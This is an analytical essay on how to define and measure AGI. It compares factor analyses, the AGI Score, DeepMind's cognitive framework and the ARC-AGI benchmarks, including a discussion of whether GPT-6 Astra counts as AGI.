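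Estimates of the number of factors vary. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. The difference arose partly because the studies used different rules for deciding when a factor is real. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on AI evaluation, attributes such disagreements mainly to the changing population of models and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent all cognitive tasks.

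A general factor is a property of the group of systems tested, so it can't show how general any one of them is. All these studies are of language models. If someone added a hundred specialised systems like Stockfish and AlphaFold, each excelling at one test and scoring zero on the rest, the correlations would drop and the general factor could disappear, even though the language models would be as capable as before.

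More studies of this kind are unlikely to settle whether the world is deep or contingent, since both produce the same correlations. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained them for, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Before-and-after comparisons by the developers would be better evidence.

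Comparing models with people is even harder. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts language models, benchmarks and several levels of human ability on a single scale. It calls this "arguably quite objectionable" because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The post then tries four scales instead.

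## What do tests modelled on human psychology show?

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test them. Researchers can use this work to test a machine on each ability. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety did so in October 2025, and Google DeepMind proposed its own version in March 2026.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering the gist of a story, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow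 this theory.

The AGI Score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is AGI by this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The table gives each result as a percentage of the points available for that ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
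| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra, probability and calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
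| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Telling which of two notes is higher | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copying as much text as possible in a minute | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Seventeen came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and ten from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott explain that this is because the models stop learning once their training ends and start each new session from the same state.

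Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's jagged because it includes both very high and very low scores. The ten scores hide some of this unevenness because each is itself a total. Retrieval, for instance, has six points for fluency and four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Both models got four points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations, so their score of 40 combines a fairly good result with a complete failure.

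The AGI Score can also miss partial progress. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, but Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark. The earlier GPT-4o scored 43.8% and people averaged 88.9%, so GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed benchmark. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exact questions, and the tests can improve without changing the definition. However, two careful graders may give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this drawback and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

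No 2026 model has an official score. In August the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja had given a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident, but he did not score them. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, even Gary Marcus, another co-author, used a different list of ten requirements when he disputed the claims about GPT-6 Astra in September. Forrester also observes that what Astra learned during a test disappeared when the run ended. This suggests a continuing weakness in long-term storage, but one observation can't replace grading the model on all the tasks.

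### Turning ten scores into one

The AGI Score is a plain average, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Other formulas give very different results for the same GPT-5 profile:

| Aggregation rule | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Average | 57 |
| Median | 50 |
| Geometric mean, with 1% in place of the zero | 39 |
| Geometric mean, with a millionth of full scale in place of the zero | 15 |
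| Geometric mean, with the true zero | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0 |

The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, and it favours systems with balanced scores. The imaginary System A, with scores of 90 and 20, had a higher average than System B, with 60 and 45, but B has the higher geometric mean, 52 to 42.

A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so people who use it often replace the zero with a small number. For GPT-5, using one millionth instead of 1% changes the result by more than 20 points, even though a fifty-question memory test could not distinguish between those two levels of true ability.

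Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid committing to one rule by using a whole family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily. As p becomes very negative, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. With each zero replaced by a millionth of full scale, this average is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

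Those figures depend on the range of p and the substitute for zero, both of which Fourati had to choose. His method gives GPT-5 about 23% on the scores in the table above. (He started from an average of 58%, not 57%.) Replacing the zero with 1% raises this to about 36%. Keeping his substitute but using only values of p between 0 and 1 raises it to about 45%. GPT-5 scores roughly three times as high as GPT-4 in all three versions, so the comparison between the models is more stable than either model's distance from 100%.

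Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and so would in effect have amnesia. Fourati's method would score that system at about 38%.

### Is there a reason to prefer one rule?

The definition of AGI doesn't determine which of these rules to use, because a system that scores 100 on all ten abilities scores 100 under every rule. The rules give different results only for systems that score below 100 on at least one ability.

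Fourati argues for penalising imbalance because abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, and engineers often find that one component limits a whole machine. Hendrycks and colleagues argue much the same when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. That comparison fits poorly with their decision to use an average.

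Fourati also points out that his results are closer to scores on some difficult benchmarks than the plain average is. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard set of language tasks. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human-level ability are different quantities, and there is no particular reason for them to match. The match with ARC-AGI-2 also looks like a coincidence of timing. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 84.6% on that benchmark, whereas a system with a zero on any of the ten abilities can't score more than about 38% on Fourati's measure, however good it is at puzzles.

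A better justification would start from the work people want the system to do. Suppose each score is the chance of success at a step that needs that ability. If every task needs one ability, and all ten come up equally often, the average score is the share of tasks the system completes. If a task needs several abilities, and failures are independent, the chance of completing it is the product of their scores. On a task that needs reading (100%), reasoning (70%) and working memory (40%), GPT-5 would succeed 28% of the time. It would never succeed on a task that also needs long-term storage, where it scores 0%, and this is the argument for the lowest-score rule.

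Real jobs mix these cases in varying proportions. If half of an assistant's tasks depend only on remembering what happened in earlier weeks, and the rest draw equally on the other nine abilities, GPT-5's weighted average falls from 57% to 32%. Each rule can therefore be justified for some pattern of work, but a general-purpose total would need evidence about which abilities people's tasks require and how often. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point without that evidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable too. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

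An average can mislead users even when the weights look fair. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system to a bridge held up by pylons at the points where the system's knowledge is solid. Half of the spans are 2 metres long and safe, and the other half are 8 metres long and sag. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average that someone walking across experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate only 6 metres and rely on the engineer's figure, they will wrongly decide to cross.

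In Gans's model, doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones, so the system improves while staying just as jagged. Seeing the pylons would help the walker more, because they could then cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. A published profile helps in this way only if users can tell which abilities their task needs, and with language models a small change in wording can turn a good answer into a bad one.

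### DeepMind's cognitive framework

The framework that Burnell and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind has no overall total. It has ten faculties, drawn from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
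- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

DeepMind's list of faculties differs from the AGI Score's in ways that would affect a total. Mathematics and speed each make up a tenth of the AGI Score, but neither is a faculty of its own in DeepMind's framework, while learning and metacognition both are. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

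Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want held-out tasks, which developers have never seen, and an independent party to check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, because a system may be good at multiple-choice questions and bad at giving the same answers in its own words. People would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's profile would show where it ranks among them on each faculty. The testers would also report how uncertain each ranking is, since the same model can give very different results when it repeats a task.

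This mostly postpones the aggregation problem. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling events and remembering to do something later. Testers still have to combine the test results for these abilities into one memory score, and Burnell and colleagues do not specify how.

Their examples of how to read a profile also include a standard that depends on a system's lowest score. One hypothetical system scores above the human median on all ten faculties, and they expect it to do well in many real settings. Far fewer people score above the median on all ten faculties than on any one of them. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, about the level psychologists find between mental tests, only one person in eleven would score above the median on all ten. Most people would fall below it on at least one faculty, so a system could fail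 this standard and still be no more uneven than an ordinary adult.

Burnell and colleagues judged existing tests too patchy to apply the framework to real models. The largest gaps were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill these gaps, they announced a contest on the data science site Kaggle in March 2026, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five faculties.

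In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes developing the contest's winning entry for executive functions with a partner. Another entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested seven models on metacognition with 100 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.53, and the small open model Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. These scores compare the models on the entry's own scale, so 0.58 does not mean that Claude did better than 58% of people.

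*Gubernaut* (2026) uses the framework to describe what a single component, a control layer that regulates simulated emotional state, adds to an AI agent. The paper claims measured effects on two of the ten faculties and behavioural evidence for a third, and attributes other faculties, such as reasoning, to the underlying model. The framework was meant to compare a full profile of a real system with a human sample, and none of this work does so.

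### Which people to compare with

The choice of human comparison group can change the conclusion about a system as much as the choice of formula. Levels of AGI compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, the AGI Score compares it with a well-educated adult, and DeepMind's newer framework compares it with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school.

Suppose that 20 people in a representative sample of 1,000 know how to draft a contract. A system drafts contracts better than the other 980 people and five of the skilled 20. It outperforms 98.5% of the sample but only 25% of the skilled group, so a law firm would be right not to use it.

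Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends comparing AI with skilled people by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random. The comparison makes sense for predicting how AI will affect employment, but it is a strange standard for general intelligence because nobody is skilled at everything. A system that matched the median lawyer at law, the median nurse at nursing and the median programmer at programming would be far more versatile than any of them.

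Hendrycks and colleagues say the AGI Score measures mental abilities and does not directly predict automation. They wanted to avoid comparing machines with the combined knowledge of all educated people, but they concede that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not someone who merely has a degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus, and some can't keep a musical beat, so a typical graduate would probably score below 100%, though nobody knows how far below without human results. GPT-5's 57% may therefore understate how close it is to an ordinary well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

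A representative sample is suitable for comparing a system with people in general. It includes enough ordinary variation to show whether a weakness is unusual, and testers can recruit the same kind of sample again. Its main limitation is that any sample of practical size will contain few or no outstanding performers. Burnell and colleagues say this is why a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

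### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

A psychological test measures an ability only indirectly. In people, a large vocabulary is a fair sign of being good at learning, because people who learn easily tend to pick up more words from similar experience. A language model has read more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so its vocabulary is much weaker evidence of how well it would learn something new.

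Raven's Progressive Matrices is a well-known test of reasoning. Each question is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person has to work out the pattern and choose the missing piece. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people when given the images, but score 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions of the same puzzles, enough to beat most people. Similarly, an engineer found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic made models much worse at them. Most people see the shapes without effort, so differences between their scores mainly reflect reasoning, while differences between models' scores may mainly reflect how well they process the images.

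Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness is probably in perception. They may be right, although whoever wrote the description had already done part of the task by picking out the shapes and their positions. GPT-5 lost two points for inferring rules, three for visual working memory and two for visual reasoning. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, a single difficulty with seeing could account for much of that loss. This would be a further problem for the AGI Score, because it would count the same weakness under three of its ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities overlap and that many of their tests combine several of them.

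A model can also succeed because it saw the questions during training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar new ones, and treat success on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues rely on held-out tasks. Both precautions help against memorised answers, but neither can show that an unseen vocabulary test measures a machine's learning ability.

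The two teams disagree more deeply about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for a system's use of strengths in one area to cover for weaknesses in another. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge record of earlier work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the internet. They argue that such methods are inefficient, stop working once weeks of experience have accumulated, and give a false impression of generality. Burnell and colleagues are interested in what a system accomplishes, however it does so, and would test it with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge measures search ability if the system can search the internet, so they want testers to decide case by case which tools to allow and to give people the same ones.

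A chatbot that saves notes after each conversation and looks them up in the next could pass some of the AGI Score's memory tasks, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day. A grader who judged only the answers would give it credit, but one who took the warning about contortions seriously might give it none. That decision could change the total score by up to ten points. Similarly, a diary doesn't cure amnesia, but a good one can help someone with amnesia do more.

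Comparing people's and machines' errors as well as their scores can help show whether a test works similarly in both. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 models with human data on errors, confidence, and which tasks have scores that tend to rise together. If a model scores as high as a person but makes quite different mistakes, it is probably solving the problems differently, and its score may be a poor guide to its performance on other tasks. Earlier comparisons that *CogBattery* reviews found psychological effects that ran in the same direction in models and people but differed in other ways.

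Burnell and colleagues expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to AI, and they note that some systems have abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. They still think that a system that falls behind people on any of the ten faculties lacks the full generality of human intelligence. The practical effect of such a weakness is less clear, and they say that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. Researchers could test this directly by drawing up profiles for several models, using the profiles to predict which models will fail at particular jobs, and then giving the models those jobs.

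## Is the speed of learning a better test than performance?

Apart from a few tests of learning and memory, the scores discussed so far measure what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) objects that developers can raise this performance as much as they want by building knowledge of a task into the program or adding training data. At the extreme, a program could store an enormous table of situations in a video game, each with a good move, and always copy the move from the most similar entry. With enough entries it would play superbly, but it would have learned nothing it could use in a different game.

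Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used some broader ability to learn it. The inference fails for a program whose designers supplied the knowledge. Chollet thinks this explains the AI effect, and that critics who refused to call chess programs intelligent had a point, because the intelligence was the programmers'.

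Performance is still the right measure when people only want a system to do a known task, as Chollet accepts. A hospital has no reason to care how many X-rays a program needed to learn to read them well. The speed of learning matters more when nobody knows what the next task will be.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains for the knowledge and experience it uses. His definition also takes into account the range of tasks and how much generalization they require.

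The scope is the range of tasks under consideration, each weighted by how much it matters. Chollet says the choice of weights is subjective and recommends tasks that matter to people.

Priors are what the system already knows about a task when it starts. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a chess program is barely penalized for also knowing the capital of Peru.

Experience is the relevant new information that a system receives while learning. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful from the first ten of a hundred examples, only those ten count as experience, while all hundred count for a slower learner that needs them.

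Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice. Suppose a system learns in practice that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if the number is above zero". If the test then includes −0.1 and the correct answer is "yes", that rule fails, but a longer rule that gives each number the same answer as the nearest known number succeeds. When the shortest rule from practice also passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and success is no evidence of intelligence.

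Each task contributes roughly this much to the total, before weighting:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, 1, on a task with a difficulty of 0.3, so an ordinary exam would give them equal marks. The first started with half of the solution built in and got another tenth from practice, so it scores 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.5. The second started with a tenth and got two tenths from practice, so it scores 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.

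"Speed" here means how little information a system needs to learn, regardless of how long it takes. A system that thinks for a week about three examples can score higher than one that takes a second but needs a thousand. Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because its terms depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet therefore designed a test that tries to give all test-takers similar priors and the same small amount of experience, so that the remaining differences in skill would reflect intelligence.

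### From puzzles to games

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a collection of 1,000 puzzles. Each one shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has a red shape and a blue shape, and in the second the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw its partner from scratch, with every square correct. The puzzles use no words and rely on ideas that people seem to have from a very early age, such as objects, contact, symmetry and small numbers.

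The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. The latest scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which ARC Prize added to its leaderboard on 17 November 2026.

| Version | Task | Early AI score | Latest score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% | Two testers scored 97% and 98% |
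| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | 0 to 1.3% (March 2025) | 95.8% | Average of 60%; at least two people solved each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Win unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.1 to 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% | 100% means matching the median successful player |

The first winning program, in 2020, searched through combinations of handwritten operations. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), recounts that language models then grew for years without making much progress on the puzzles. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which worked through long chains of reasoning before answering. This is good evidence that the puzzles tested something more knowledge alone did not provide.

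ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used harder puzzles, which took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. According to eWeek, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3% at launch and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored zero. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a program by Yi-Chia Chen reached 91.25% on the secret puzzles without an internet connection. The previous year's winner had scored 24%.

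ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid and has a few controls, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score for a level is the number of actions in the human baseline divided by the number the system takes, with the result squared. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

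The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 is demanding because it leaves out players who got stuck. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes every game as solvable by people, meaning that at least two members of a panel of about ten finished it. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

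momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, accuses the foundation of choosing its scoring rules to guarantee high human scores and punish any system slightly below them. The complaint is partly fair, because squaring does exaggerate small shortfalls. But it can't explain the launch scores. The foundation stops a system after five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A total of 0.5% therefore means that the system completed no more than an eighth of the levels, counting later levels for more, as the foundation does. The models were mostly failing to finish levels at all.

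### Flaws corrected or standards moved?

ARC Prize acknowledges that its tests keep changing, but on its account the definition of AGI stays the same. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each version of the test to measure the remaining gap between AI and that standard. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target".

The third version did correct real flaws. In 2019, before machines had passed, Chollet listed the fixed question-and-answer format as a weakness and suggested letting the solver try things out and scoring it by how much feedback it needed.

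The other flaw was that developers had found a way to raise scores through extensive training, which the test was designed to prevent. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a trial in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much that data contributed to its score.

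Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on only ARC puzzles, an approach closer to Chollet's original question. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card and solved 44% of the public test puzzles. By Chollet's definition, that could represent more intelligence than a score of 98.5% from a model trained on much of the internet. The leaderboard can't show which is more intelligent because its scores aren't adjusted for what a model learned beforehand.

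The second version looks more like a harder form of the same test, since it required longer reasoning in the same format. The series' designers look for tasks that people can do and current AI can't, so each version starts near zero however much AI has improved. A drop from 98% on one version to 3% on the next therefore doesn't mean that AI has become less capable, and the gains on each version can't be added up to measure total progress.

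ARC Prize also gives new models the older tests, which allows some comparison. In November 2026, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. A system can evidently be good at learning a rule from examples, as the first two versions require, and very bad at learning a game by playing it, as the third requires. The speed of learning may therefore vary as much from task to task as performance does.

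The next version may depart further from ordinary human ability. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, which is the subject of ARC-AGI-4 according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Most people never invent anything important, so a test that required this would be harder to defend as a measure of what any human can learn.

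### Was it the model or the harness?

GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, less than six months after the benchmark's launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on 55 private games. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

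| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved. When it wasn't preserved, the score depended heavily on the setting, and oddly, "none" beat "low". This suggests that Astra could work out the games fairly easily, and that the hard part in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out.

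In the Provider Adapter results, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, because it thought AI would have to explore much more even when it eventually won.

However, only moves in the game count as actions, and thinking between moves does not. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra used about half as many actions as people but cost more than 25 times as much, so whether a machine learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on which resource we count. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the series, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

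The score also depends on whether we test the model alone or the complete system. The Next Web credits the harness in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on the AGI claims, says more cautiously that 62.7% is closer to the ability of the model alone, and 99.9% to that of a complete, optimised system.

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. In its spring report, it promised to measure official scores without them, after an experiment with a harness from Duke University. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a game called TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. Researchers had built the harness around a few public games, so much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% was theirs rather than the model's.

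The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses features that OpenAI designed for managing long conversations in general. It stores the model's thoughts but doesn't contain a strategy for the games, so crediting the adapter instead of the model with the result is misleading. People in the study didn't forget their reasoning after every move either, so 99.9% seems the fairer figure for a comparison with humans. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same interface.

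Burnell and colleagues would also favour testing the complete system, and they note that the human brain has specialised modules too. But their calculator objection applies to PRO-LONG, another harness, which let Astra run code. Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game and a program to predict how guards would move. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such help. An employer would probably want to know about the tools as well, since employees can use them.

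ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had also said at the launch that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do. They also test learning only within a single game, so a system could do very well in every game without remembering any of them afterwards. *PotARCin* (2026), which studies whether models can reuse the rules they infer in ARC-AGI-1, makes a similar distinction between learning inside one task and continual learning.

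Still, when the foundation released its human data, it had used the gap as evidence that AGI hadn't been achieved: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Failing a test that any AGI should pass is strong evidence that a system isn't AGI, while passing only removes that evidence.

### Speed of adaptation as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

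They argue that performance-based definitions require checking an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas learning-based definitions have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. They count Chollet's definition among the latter but object to its use of the word "general". The practical difference between the two proposals is smaller than this objection suggests, because both reward learning over stored skill and differ mainly in whether human abilities should define the range of tasks.

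One advantage of measuring learning speed is that testers don't have to examine a system on everything it might ever do. They can give it a sample of unfamiliar tasks and see how quickly it learns them, which is some evidence of how quickly it would learn tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

But someone still has to choose the sample of tasks and decide which ones are "important". Suppose System E takes 2 hours to learn to draft contracts and 40 hours to learn to weld, while System F takes 10 hours for each. F is faster on an ordinary average, at 10 hours to 21, but E is faster on the geometric mean, at about 9 hours to 10. If only contract drafting counts as important, E is five times as fast.

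Testers also have to decide how well a system must perform a task to count as having learned it. One system might need ten examples to become passable and two hundred to become expert, while another needs twenty to become passable and fifty to become expert. Which one learns faster depends on the level of skill required, so Chollet requires that level to be fixed in any comparison of learning efficiency.

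Prior knowledge is harder to control for. A system that has already practised welding will "learn" it almost immediately, so a company could make its system appear to learn quickly by training it on likely test tasks beforehand. Chollet's formula corrects for this by dividing by priors, but outside testers rarely know what a system has been trained on. The best available substitute is to use new tasks designed in secret. ARC-AGI-3 uses such tasks, but they cover only one small kind of game.

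## Why did experts disagree on whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI?

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI even after the model scored nearly perfectly on the games. Others had already concluded that it was AGI, or might be.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler, 2026).

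In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman recalled reading Turing's 1950 paper when he was learning to program, and praised Turing for replacing an undefined question with a well-defined test. But he called AGI "blurry" and offered no such test for it. He said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, and that this hadn't happened. He expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. A survey could check that prediction, but it would measure how people use the word rather than what Astra can do.

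His colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that a week earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there.

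A few days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with another 400,000 on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration in 2026. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. If he was right then, AGI already existed before Astra launched. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for a test, and neither he nor Brockman named one.

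### Astra's results

AGI Society therefore measured Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark for AI agents. Astra also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a text-only command line, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

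These results are uneven, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at automation. A human baseline would make each score easier to interpret. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be impressive if skilled office workers scored 30%, but a serious weakness if they scored 95%.

TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* notes that several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general test scores should explain why those models were not already AGI.

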